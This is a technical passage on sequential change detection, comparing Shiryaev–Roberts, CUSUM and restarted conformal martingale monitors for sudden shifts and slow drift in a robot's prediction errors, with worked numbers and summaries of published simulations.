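The Shiryaev–Roberts form adds up the wealth of all gamblers, and the CUSUM (cumulative sum) form keeps only the richest. If *L* is the payoff at step *t*, they follow

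Shiryaev–Roberts: *Mₜ* = *L* × (*Mₜ*₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM: *Mₜ* = *L* × max(*Mₜ*₋₁, 1),

with *M*₀ = 0. CUSUM amounts to topping up a single gambler to a wealth of 1 before any bet for which less is left. This is a natural repair for lost wealth, but the extra money removes the 5% limit.

For an average run length of at least 10,000, the logarithm of the threshold is 9.2, so detection in the running example takes about 74 steps. The table compares this with the other methods. "Slower weights" are the restart shares 1/ln(*e* + *k* − 1) − 1/ln(*e* + *k*), which Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) recommend. All figures use the average growth rate and ignore the small contributions of gamblers who started near the change.

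| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Wet from the start | After 1,000 good steps | After 1,000,000 good steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler | At most 5% ever | 24 | 1,024 | 1,000,024 |
| Restarts, shares 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | At most 5% ever | 30 | 135 | 245 |
| Restarts, slower weights | At most 5% ever | 35 | 110 | 177 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, γ = 10,000 | Average run length at least 10,000 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

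The monitor in the last row could raise about 100 false alarms over a million good steps, although it looks best for late changes. Raising γ to 288,000 steps, the length of an eight-hour shift, adds only 27 steps to the delay.

An e-detector can also limit the probability of a false alarm over a known period. That probability is at most *m*/γ for the first *m* steps, by the same argument applied at the alarm or step *m*, whichever comes first. Setting γ to 20 times 288,000 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole shift, and the delay is about 125 steps whenever the change comes. This may be the most practical choice for a robot that returns to a workshop every evening.

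With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM. To show how conservative the CUSUM threshold can be, Shin and colleagues consider a gambler who never bets. The Shiryaev–Roberts total then reaches the threshold γ at step γ, while CUSUM stays at 1. They recommend Shiryaev–Roberts unless the engineer can work out a lower CUSUM threshold, for example by simulation. Finding one requires knowing how the unchanged system behaves.

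They applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was an average difference of at most −1, and they otherwise assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, the monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This is a single example, but it shows that the method needs no model of how scores vary.

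An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a gambler who does not know the shift can average the e-detectors for several candidate shifts. With eight candidates, this adds at most 17 steps in the running example.

### Conformal martingales after a quiet period

*Retrain or not retrain* introduced CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions of conformal martingales because an ordinary conformal martingale may take a long time to recover lost capital. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, even for a gambler who knows the new distribution.

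In their example, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1 until the change and then tend to be larger. Before the change, the gambler loses an average of 0.041 in log-wealth per step. After it, each step can add at most 0.459, so recovering the loss takes at least about 9% as many steps as came before the change. If the change came after an hour of driving, recovery would take more than five minutes.

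They also construct cases in which the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions have delays of at least order √γ, although delays of order ln γ should be possible. One of these cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gambler bets on larger values, but after the change the values only cluster closer to the middle. This bet would lose money from any starting point.

In their other case, the older CUSUM version has a real flaw. The gambler splits the capital between a bold bet on large values and a cautious bet on small ones. The cautious bet loses less before the change, and after 1,000 steps it holds practically all the money. The older CUSUM version divides current total wealth by total wealth at some earlier step, so it keeps this uneven split, and almost no money is on the bold bet when the values become larger. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart the whole mixture at every step, so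 each new gambler begins with the original split.

The simulations moved the mean of normal data from 0 to 1.2 after *T* clean observations and ran each stream for another 5*T* steps. Each setting used 50 streams and a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Clean observations | Ordinary martingale: detected | Restarted: detected | Restarted: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | not within 1,250 |
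| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

This comparison puts the ordinary martingale at a disadvantage because both methods used the power bet with ε = 0.15, which loses about 1.05 in log-wealth per clean step. After 2,000 clean steps, the ordinary martingale's log-wealth has fallen by about 2,100. A more cautious bet would have lost far less. The restarted monitor missed many early changes, presumably because shifted values contaminated the reference pool before its martingales had grown enough to raise an alarm.

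### The shortest possible delay

Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, as *T* grows, a restarted monitor can detect the change within about

ln *T* / *D*

steps while keeping its limit on false alarms. For late changes, no monitor with the same limit can improve on this rate, even if it knows both distributions. With an average run length of γ, the corresponding rate is ln γ / *D*, which is optimal among monitors that also keep early false alarms rare.

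For the running example with *T* = 1,000, the formula gives 55 steps, half the 110 in the earlier table. The other 55 come from the alarm threshold and a term of 2 ln ln *T*. The formula ignores both because they become negligible in the limit, but they are not negligible for a robot.

To reach the optimal rate when both distributions are unknown, the monitor has to learn which scores have become more common. It fits a histogram to recent conformal ranks, reorders the ranks so that the common ones count as large, and bets on large ranks. It must learn only from past ranks, not from the observations themselves. Otherwise, it could assign a score of 0 to every previously seen value and 1 to any new value, and each new observation would rank highest even if nothing had changed.

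The learning step has little practical use with the published settings. The number of histogram bins grows with the eighth root of ln *T*, rounded down to a power of two, so the histogram has only one bin until about step 10¹¹¹. A histogram with one bin leaves the ranks in their original order, so the monitor can gain evidence of a change only if the scores rise. The number of calculations per step also grows with the square of elapsed time. The simulations used a fixed score and a fixed bet, so they don't test the learned version. An engineer would do better to treat the theorem as a benchmark and choose the score by hand.

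The theory lets *T* grow because a fixed *T* rules out reliable detection. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the change comes after a fixed number of observations, no monitor that is valid for every distribution can detect all changes with certainty. For some changes, any such monitor's chance of an alarm is at most α or barely above it. This result generalises the earlier limit for a robot with only 20 clean errors, and both hold because waiting longer provides no more data from the old distribution. The result does not apply to a gambler who trusts the model's predicted distribution.

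### Betting as investment

Liu and colleagues apply restarts to the conditional conformal martingale, which compares new scores with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. Earlier versions learned the stake with a method that required tuning several settings, including a warm-up period and a minimum stake.

Liu and colleagues describe every possible bet as a portfolio of three assets. Cash keeps its value, the "up" asset is the largest possible bet on high scores, and the "down" asset is the largest possible bet on low ones. With 1,000 reference scores and the 1% error allowance used earlier, a score at the 95th percentile multiplies money in the up asset by 1.72 and money in the down asset by 0.09. For that score, a gambler with half their capital in cash and half in the up asset multiplies their wealth by 1.36.

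This allows them to use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which starts with capital spread over all fixed portfolios and lets each part grow or shrink. After *m* steps, its log-wealth is at most ln(2*m* + 1) below that of the best fixed portfolio, whatever the data. The monitor starts a new universal portfolio at every step, with shares that fall about as slowly as the "slower weights" above. Starting after 1,000 good steps lowers log-wealth by 11.1, and learning the stake over the next 50 steps lowers it by at most another 4.6.

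In general, not knowing the change time *t*₀ increases the evidence needed for an alarm by about ln *t*₀ + 2 ln ln *t*₀. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with a false-alarm probability below 1 can avoid the ln *t*₀ term. If we divide the period from step *t* to step 2*t* into windows of *d* steps, the first alarm can fall in only one of them, so under the null hypothesis the probabilities for all the windows add up to at most α. At least one window therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most about α*d*/*t*. If the change comes at the start of that window, its *d* observations must provide evidence of order ln(*t*/α) to make an alarm there likely.

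The experiments on sudden shifts used 1,000 reference scores and a 5% test level. The synthetic tests had 100 runs per setting, and the photograph tests covered 15 kinds of corruption with 10 random orderings each. The table gives the median delay in steps.

| Change | Good steps before it | Restarted portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, mean moves by 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
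| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Normal scores, mean moves by 2 | 4,000 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

The large gap for photographs with no quiet period arises mostly because the competing methods place no bets during a warm-up of about 50 steps. When the warm-up fell on clean images and the corruption began after only 125 of them, the conditional martingale detected it in 28 steps, slightly faster than the restarted portfolio, which took 33. With only 100 reference images, the standard martingale remained faster for quiet periods of up to 1,000 images because its reference pool kept growing.

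In the synthetic tests, the rival methods were slow mainly because their stakes were too small. After thousands of uneventful steps, their learning rule had settled on stakes near zero and needed many shifted observations to raise them. Lost wealth mattered less, since their median log-wealth at the moment of the change was only between −1 and 0. Betting very little protects wealth but delays detection. Restarts help with both problems because a new martingale starts with no losses and no stakes learned from earlier data.

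The exact method needs a lot of memory for a robot. The faster of two implementations processed 12,000 steps in 43 seconds on one processor core, which is fast enough for ten steps per second, but it used 7.8 gigabytes of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 steps, or 33 minutes of driving. An engineer could replace the continuous range of portfolios with 20 fixed ones and apply the simple update for restarts to each. The computation per step would then stay constant, and having to learn which portfolio is best would reduce log wealth by at most ln 20, or 3.0, relative to the best of the 20.

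### Restarts on dependent transitions

Both analyses assume independent observations, but successive transitions are rarely independent. Restarts are still safe for bets against the model's predicted distribution or against a limit on the miss probability, because these bets only have to be fair given the past. Shin and colleagues' guarantee on the average run length even holds when the time of the change depends on earlier data, as it would if a steering error took the robot onto the ice.

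The delay formulas are less reliable because they assume one fixed distribution after the change. A controller that slows down on ice, for example, also changes the prediction errors that follow. Positive correlation between errors also makes delays vary more from run to run.

With conformal p-values, the false-alarm limit depends on the scores being exchangeable, and restarts can make a violation of exchangeability more harmful. A single long-running gambler loses wealth in calm conditions, which helps prevent a false alarm when a gust of wind causes a cluster of large errors. A gambler who starts just before the gust lacks this protection. In the running example, after 1,000 good steps, errors that resemble a shift of 0.5 would have to last about 100 seconds to trigger the single gambler's alarm, but only 11 seconds to trigger the restarted monitor with the slower weights. Engineers who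 replay a monitor on unchanged recordings should therefore test the restarted version, using recordings that include gusts and other temporary disturbances.

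## Power against slow drift

Restarts help with a change that comes late, but the delays calculated so far hold only if the change is also sudden. Many faults develop gradually, as when tyres wear, batteries age or mud builds up on wheels. In slow drift, the model's average error grows by a small amount at every step, so no single step looks different from the one before.

In the running example, the standardised errors have mean 0 while the model is right. Suppose the mean then grows by δ per step, reaching δ*n* after *n* steps. With δ = 0.001, which is 0.0008 cm, after 500 steps (50 seconds) the robot falls short by as much as it does on wet ground. Mud building up on the wheels might cause drift this fast. Tyre wear is far slower. If a wheel loses 1% of its radius over 100 hours of driving, the robot ends up advancing 9.9 cm per step instead of 10 cm, and δ is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸.

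### The best possible detection time

A gambler who knows when the drift began and how fast it grows would bet on a shift of δ at the first step, 2δ at the second, and so on. The bet at step *i* adds δ²*i*²/2 to log-wealth on average. After *n* steps the total is about

δ²*n*³/6,

which reaches ln 20 when *n* is about 2.62 × δ^(−2/3). For δ = 0.001, that is 262 steps. The mean error is then 0.26 standard deviations, or 0.21 cm per step, which adds up to about 5 cm over the planner's 25-step path. Individual runs vary, and about 80% would raise the alarm between steps 175 and 330.

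| Drift per step | Steps to alarm | Driving time | Shortfall per step at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56 | 5.6 s | 0.45 cm |
| 0.001 | 262 | 26 s | 0.21 cm |
| 0.0001 | 1,216 | 2 min | 0.10 cm |
| 0.00001 | 5,640 | 9 min | 0.045 cm |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ (tyre wear) | 246,000 | 7 h | 0.007 cm |

A drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, but the error at the alarm is less than half as large. The informed gambler would detect the worn tyre when the robot was falling short by less than a tenth of a millimetre per step. That error is too small to matter for planning, and almost any learned model starts out with larger ones. Slow drift therefore leaves enough evidence, but most practical monitors discard much of it.

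Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove a general version of this calculation for independent observations. They add up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed and unchanged distributions at each step, and count the steps until the sum reaches the logarithm of the required average run length. When that run length is large, no monitor can have a worst-case average delay shorter than this count, to a first approximation. For linear drift with δ = 0.001 and a required average run length of 10,000 steps, the formula gives 381 steps. In their example, the mean grows exponentially, as infections do early in a pandemic wave, and the delay barely depends on the required average run length.

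The same theory covers changes that fade, but the summed divergence has to grow faster than the logarithm of time. If the divergence at step *n* shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the sum grows only as fast as that logarithm, and detection becomes extremely slow.

### Drifting errors compared with their own past

A conformal test martingale with a growing reference pool ranks each error among all the earlier ones. If the drift begins at the first step, the mean error at step *i* is δ*i*, while the pool's average is about δ*i*/2. The new error exceeds that average by only half the drift, so the gambler gains a quarter as much per step. The total gain after *n* steps is about δ²*n*³/24, and the alarm at δ = 0.001 comes after 416 steps instead of 262.

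No choice of bets can improve on that average, because the divergence limit derived earlier for contaminated pools is also at most δ²*n*³/24 for a linear drift.

By the same argument, 100 clean errors from before the drift reduce the 416 steps to about 351, and 1,000 reduce them to 278. With a long enough clean period, a growing pool is nearly as good as a fixed one, because drifting errors are still a small minority of the pool when the alarm comes.

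A drift that stops early is harder to detect. Suppose the mean climbs to 0.2 over the first 200 steps and stays there. The pool gradually fills with errors of the new kind, so the total gain over an unlimited run is about 1.3, less than half of what is needed for an alarm. The gambler who trusts the model's predicted distribution has also gained 1.3 by step 200, but keeps gaining 0.02 per step and raises the alarm at about step 283.

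### A model that keeps relearning

Many robots update their model as they drive. Suppose the model corrects its forecast after every step by 5% of the latest error. To keep up with a drift of 0.001 per step, the correction must also grow by 0.001 per step, which happens once the average error reaches 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The average error that the monitor receives then stays at 0.02 while the drift continues.

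A constant shift of 0.02 gives a growth rate of 0.0002, so the best bet needs about 15,000 steps, or 25 minutes, to raise an alarm. By then the total drift would be 15 standard deviations, or 12 cm per step. This is more than the robot covers in a step, so in practice the robot would stop working before the alarm.

With an update gain *g*, the detection time is about 6*g*²/δ². Halving the drift therefore quadruples it, whereas the informed gambler with a fixed model would need only 1.6 times as long. The updates also react to noise, which makes the correction fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.16, eight times the lag. A sensitive test of the relearned model would mostly measure these fluctuations.

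The monitor has not failed here, because the model in use does fit, and an average error of 0.02 moves the end of a 25-step path by only 0.4 cm. But an operator may also want to know that the robot is changing. A tyre can wear down until it loses its grip while the forecasts stay accurate, and a monitor on the relearned model would give no warning.

### Tolerances and widening sets

A test with a tolerance does not respond to drift until the error leaves the permitted range. If the null hypothesis allows a mean error of up to 0.5, a drift of 0.001 per step takes 500 steps to reach that limit. The informed gambler then needs another 262 steps to detect it, and at step 762 the shortfall is 0.61 cm per step, or about 15 cm over a planned path. The engineer accepted the first 500 steps of delay by setting the tolerance, but the other 262 are easy to forget. Because the error keeps growing during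 those steps, the tolerance should be well below the error that would cause harm.

Interval models behave the same way. If wear lowers the success probability on the line from 0.75 by 0.0001 per step, the probability takes 1,000 steps to reach the interval's lower bound of 0.65, and no fair bet can make money on average before then. A gambler who bets against the interval too early may lose wealth, which delays the alarm further.

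Adaptive prediction sets make drift hard to detect from misses because they grow as the errors grow. In the earlier quantile tracker, with its step size of 0.1 cm, the radius changes on average by 0.1 cm times the difference between the miss rate and 10%. A drift of 0.0008 cm per step requires the radius to grow by at most that much, so a miss rate of 10.8% is enough. The 90% radius grows from 1.3 cm to about 1.8 cm after 1,000 steps and 3.4 cm after 3,000, while coverage stays near 89%. Even a test martingale designed for a miss rate of 10.8% would need around 8,600 steps to reject a rate of 10%.

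### Slow and sharp drift in the 2021 simulations

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal test martingales on three kinds of drift. They simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes and gradually raised the share of class 1, which the classifier gets wrong more often. They ran each design 50 times, with the drift starting at the first observation. The error rates below follow from their setup. The last column is a rough upper limit on the average log-wealth a test of exchangeability could gain using only whether each prediction was right.

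| Drift | Share of class 1 | Classifier's error rate | Most log-wealth available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, benign | 10% to 45%, 5 points every 75 observations | 9% to 18% | 2.4 |
| Slow, harmful | 50% to 85%, 5 points every 75 observations | 19% to 29% | 1.5 |
| Sharp, harmful | 10% to 90%, 20 points every 150 observations | 9% to 30% | 14 |

The martingales consistently detected only the sharp drift. They behaved similarly under the two slow drifts, although only one was harmful.

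The last two columns explain both findings fairly well. An alarm at the 5% level needs a log-wealth of 3, and neither slow drift allows that much on average. Their score also measures how wrong each wrong answer is, so it contains slightly more information than right or wrong. The two slow drifts look alike because each raises the error rate by nine points. A test of exchangeability responds to this rise but can't detect that the error rate started at 9% in one drift and 19% in the other.

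The labels "slow" and "sharp" are somewhat misleading. The sharp drift was only twice as fast per observation as the slow ones, but it also went more than twice as far and lasted slightly longer. The available evidence depends on speed, distance and duration, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of speed. They do show that conformal martingales without clean reference data miss small gradual changes.

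Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their own risk-tracking test, which uses the average loss since deployment, on another drift. The share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase. Because the test uses the original error rate for comparison, it can distinguish harmful drift from benign. But averaging over all observations since deployment delays detection. With a tolerance of five points, the running average doesn't exceed the limit until about observation 945, although the classifier's current error rate exceeds it from observation 401.

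### Gradual drift against a fixed reference

Liu and colleagues also tested the restarted portfolio on gradual drift. Every method started with 2,000 clean reference scores from a normal distribution. After a clean period of up to 4,000 steps, the mean grew by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 standard deviations per step until the stream ended at step 4,500. They ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the median delays alongside the calculated time for an informed gambler who also knows when the drift starts.

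| Drift per step | Clean steps first | Restarted portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale | Informed gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 | 43 |
| | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 | 43 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 27 |
| | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
| | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 | 19 |

All three methods detected the drift in every run without an earlier false alarm. Even the slowest drift reached at least 7.5 standard deviations by the end of the stream, so the delays are more informative than the detection rate. With no clean period, the restarted portfolio took about one and a half times as long as the informed gambler to detect the drift. After 4,000 clean steps, it was two to nearly three times as fast as the conditional martingale.

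For the slowest drift with no clean period, the portfolio was faster than even the best constant bet chosen with knowledge of the whole stream (65 steps against 76). That constant bet is large because the drift eventually becomes enormous, so it loses wealth while the drift is still small, whereas the portfolio increases its bet as evidence builds up.

Kuang and Xia tested the same three drift rates with 1,000 reference scores, 1,000 repetitions and no clean period. At the slowest rate, their exact-rank method reached an 80% detection rate after 68 steps, compared with 77 for the conditional martingale and 76 for the standard one. At the two faster rates, it took 44 and 33 steps, about a tenth fewer than the conditional martingale.

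Do these tables overturn the 2021 finding? I don't think the two sets of results even conflict, because they concern very different speeds.

 

The slow drifts in Podkopaev and Ramdas grew by about 0.0004 standard deviations of a right-or-wrong score per observation, and their sharp one by about 0.0009. The slowest drift in the table above is about 17 times faster than their sharp one. The fixed reference does not explain the better results, because the standard martingale, whose pool grows, also detected every drift. Its pool started with 2,000 clean scores, and 67 drifting ones barely contaminate it.

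The tables show that restarts shorten the delay when a fairly quick drift follows a long clean period. The theorem on detection delay doesn't cover gradual change, as Liu and colleagues note. When drift is slower, uncertainty in the reference set also delays detection. With 2,000 reference scores, the penalty for this uncertainty cancels any betting gains until the mean has moved by about 0.1 standard deviations. A drift of 0.015 per step takes seven steps to move the mean that far, a drift of 0.001 takes about 100, and the worn tyre takes nearly 80 hours of driving.

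### What the remedies cost

**A frozen reference model.** Monitoring a frozen copy of the model is the most effective remedy for relearning. In the ideal case, it brings the 15,000 steps back to 262. It requires a second prediction at every step, and some alarms will concern errors that the updated model has already corrected. Such an alarm justifies inspecting the robot but not stopping it. The frozen copy also needs a tolerance for error, because if it was wrong by 0.02 from the start, a good bet against exact correctness would raise an alarm after about 25 minutes without any drift.

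Some drift is so slow that a single run contains almost none of it. A battery that ages over a year behaves the same from morning to evening, so a monitor that builds a new reference pool each day will never detect the aging. The engineer has to keep a reference pool of errors from when the robot was new. Even then, the theorem of Kuang and Xia limits how small a shift any distribution-free monitor can detect within a run. With 1,000 original errors and a 5% false-alarm limit, a 95% chance of detection requires a constant shift of at least 0.104 standard deviations, or about 2 cm over a planned path. With 10,000 original errors, the minimum shift is a third as large.

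**Pooled features.** Testing each situation separately divides the evidence and delays detection. Suppose a drift of 0.001 affects all 26 combinations of cell and action on the windy line equally, and the monitor runs a separate test for each. Each test gets data from only one step in 26 and needs a higher threshold, so the informed gambler takes about 990 steps instead of 262. Pooling across a fleet speeds up detection. If 100 robots wear at the same rate and their errors are independent, multiplying their payoffs at each step brings the alarm forward to about step 56.

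Pooling can hide a fault because opposite errors cancel. A motor that grows weaker on one side pulls the robot left when it drives forwards and right when it reverses, so the average error may stay near zero. Pooling data across a fleet also dilutes a fault in a single robot. A feature that tracks the mean will miss a worn bearing that only makes the errors more variable. Kuang and Xia address this by splitting the capital between a bet on the average rank and a bet on the distance from the median. In their gradual-drift tests, the split delayed detection by only two or three steps compared with betting everything on the average rank.

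Betting on a growing error has only a small advantage over betting on a constant one. Against a drift of 0.001, the best constant bet is on a shift of 0.14, and it raises the alarm after 288 steps, only 10% longer than the bet that follows the trend. Choosing the wrong constant delays the alarm more. The log-wealth of the wet-ground bet on 0.5 falls to about −16 over the first 250 steps, and the bet raises the alarm only at step 523.

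A gambler who doesn't know the right constant can use the continuous mixture from earlier, which takes about 363 steps. Spreading the capital over possible slopes instead, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, takes about 341. That saves two seconds, but the slope bets depend on when the drift began.

Trend bets take a lot of computation because the monitor doesn't know when the drift started. CUSUM can summarise the past in one number when the shift is constant, but a monitor for drift can't discard the early data, because a new observation can move the most likely start further back. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli give an example in which the third observation moves it from step 2 to step 1. They keep a window of recent observations and try every start within it. The window must be longer than the expected delay. At an average run length of 10,000, that means at least 381 steps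 for a drift of 0.001 and about 8,200 for a drift of 0.00001. A mixture of constant bets is the better default for most robots.

**Restarts at several time scales.** Starting a new gambler at every step is wasteful against slow drift, since the exact starting time hardly matters. An informed gambler who joins 100 steps after the drift begins raises the alarm only about five steps later than one who joins at the beginning, because the first 100 steps of drift contain very little evidence.

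Suppose the drift of 0.001 begins after 1,000 good steps. If a new gambler starts at every step and the *k*th gets a share 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the capital, the alarm takes about 466 steps. If a new gambler starts every 100 steps, the relevant one is the eleventh or twelfth and has a much larger share, so the alarm takes about 365 steps. The coarse schedule also needs only a hundredth as many start times. But it could leave a skid undetected until the next gambler starts, so a sensible design puts half the capital on each schedule. The split delays the alarm for the slow drift by about ten steps.

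### The smallest drift a monitor can catch

None of these remedies makes it possible to detect every drift quickly. Take any deadline, such as one minute of driving. If the drift is slow enough, the first 600 errors have almost the same distribution as they would with no drift, so the monitor must behave almost identically in the two cases. If it rarely raises a false alarm, it will rarely raise a true one either. For a 5% false-alarm limit, the probability of an alarm within *n* steps is at most

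Φ(δ√(*n*³/3) − 1.645),

even for a gambler who knows δ and the start. Within a minute, this allows at most a 21% chance of detecting a drift of 0.0001 per step and a 6% chance for 0.00001.

For independent draws from one fixed distribution, *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) constructs tests without a deadline that are certain to reject a false null eventually, even when the alternatives come arbitrarily close to it. This doesn't contradict the formula, because the time to rejection has no upper limit.

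For a robot, the useful deadline is usually an error and not a time. If the planner can cope with a mean error of up to *E*, a drift of δ reaches that limit after *E*/δ steps, by which time the informed gambler has gained

*E*³/(6δ)

on average. The slower the drift, the more evidence there is before it does any harm. With *E* = 0.5, a 95% chance of an alarm in time is possible only for drifts slower than about 0.004 per step. Faster ones reach the limit within 130 steps, too soon for any monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit.

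A monitor with a frozen model can therefore catch drift in time only up to a certain speed, and the slowest drift it can catch depends mainly on how long the robot runs. Relearning the model adds another lower limit on speed. With an update gain of 0.05, the gambler gains at most about 100δ before the total drift reaches 0.5, so an alarm would require a drift of at least 0.03 per step. But a drift that fast reaches 0.5 in 17 steps, before any monitor would have enough evidence to raise an alarm, so on average a monitor that relearns at this rate can't catch drift of any speed in time.

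An engineer can measure which drift slopes a real monitor catches by adding artificial ramps to recordings in which nothing changed. Each replay uses one slope and one starting time, and succeeds if the alarm comes after the ramp begins and before the added error reaches *E*. If all of 59 independent replays at a given slope succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true detection rate at that slope is above 95%. The smallest slope that passes is the slowest drift the monitor can be said to catch for that error limit, false-alarm limit and run length. If the model relearns, the ramp has to be added to the recorded states before the model sees them. Adding it to the computed errors instead would leave out the effect of relearning and make the monitor look far better than it is.
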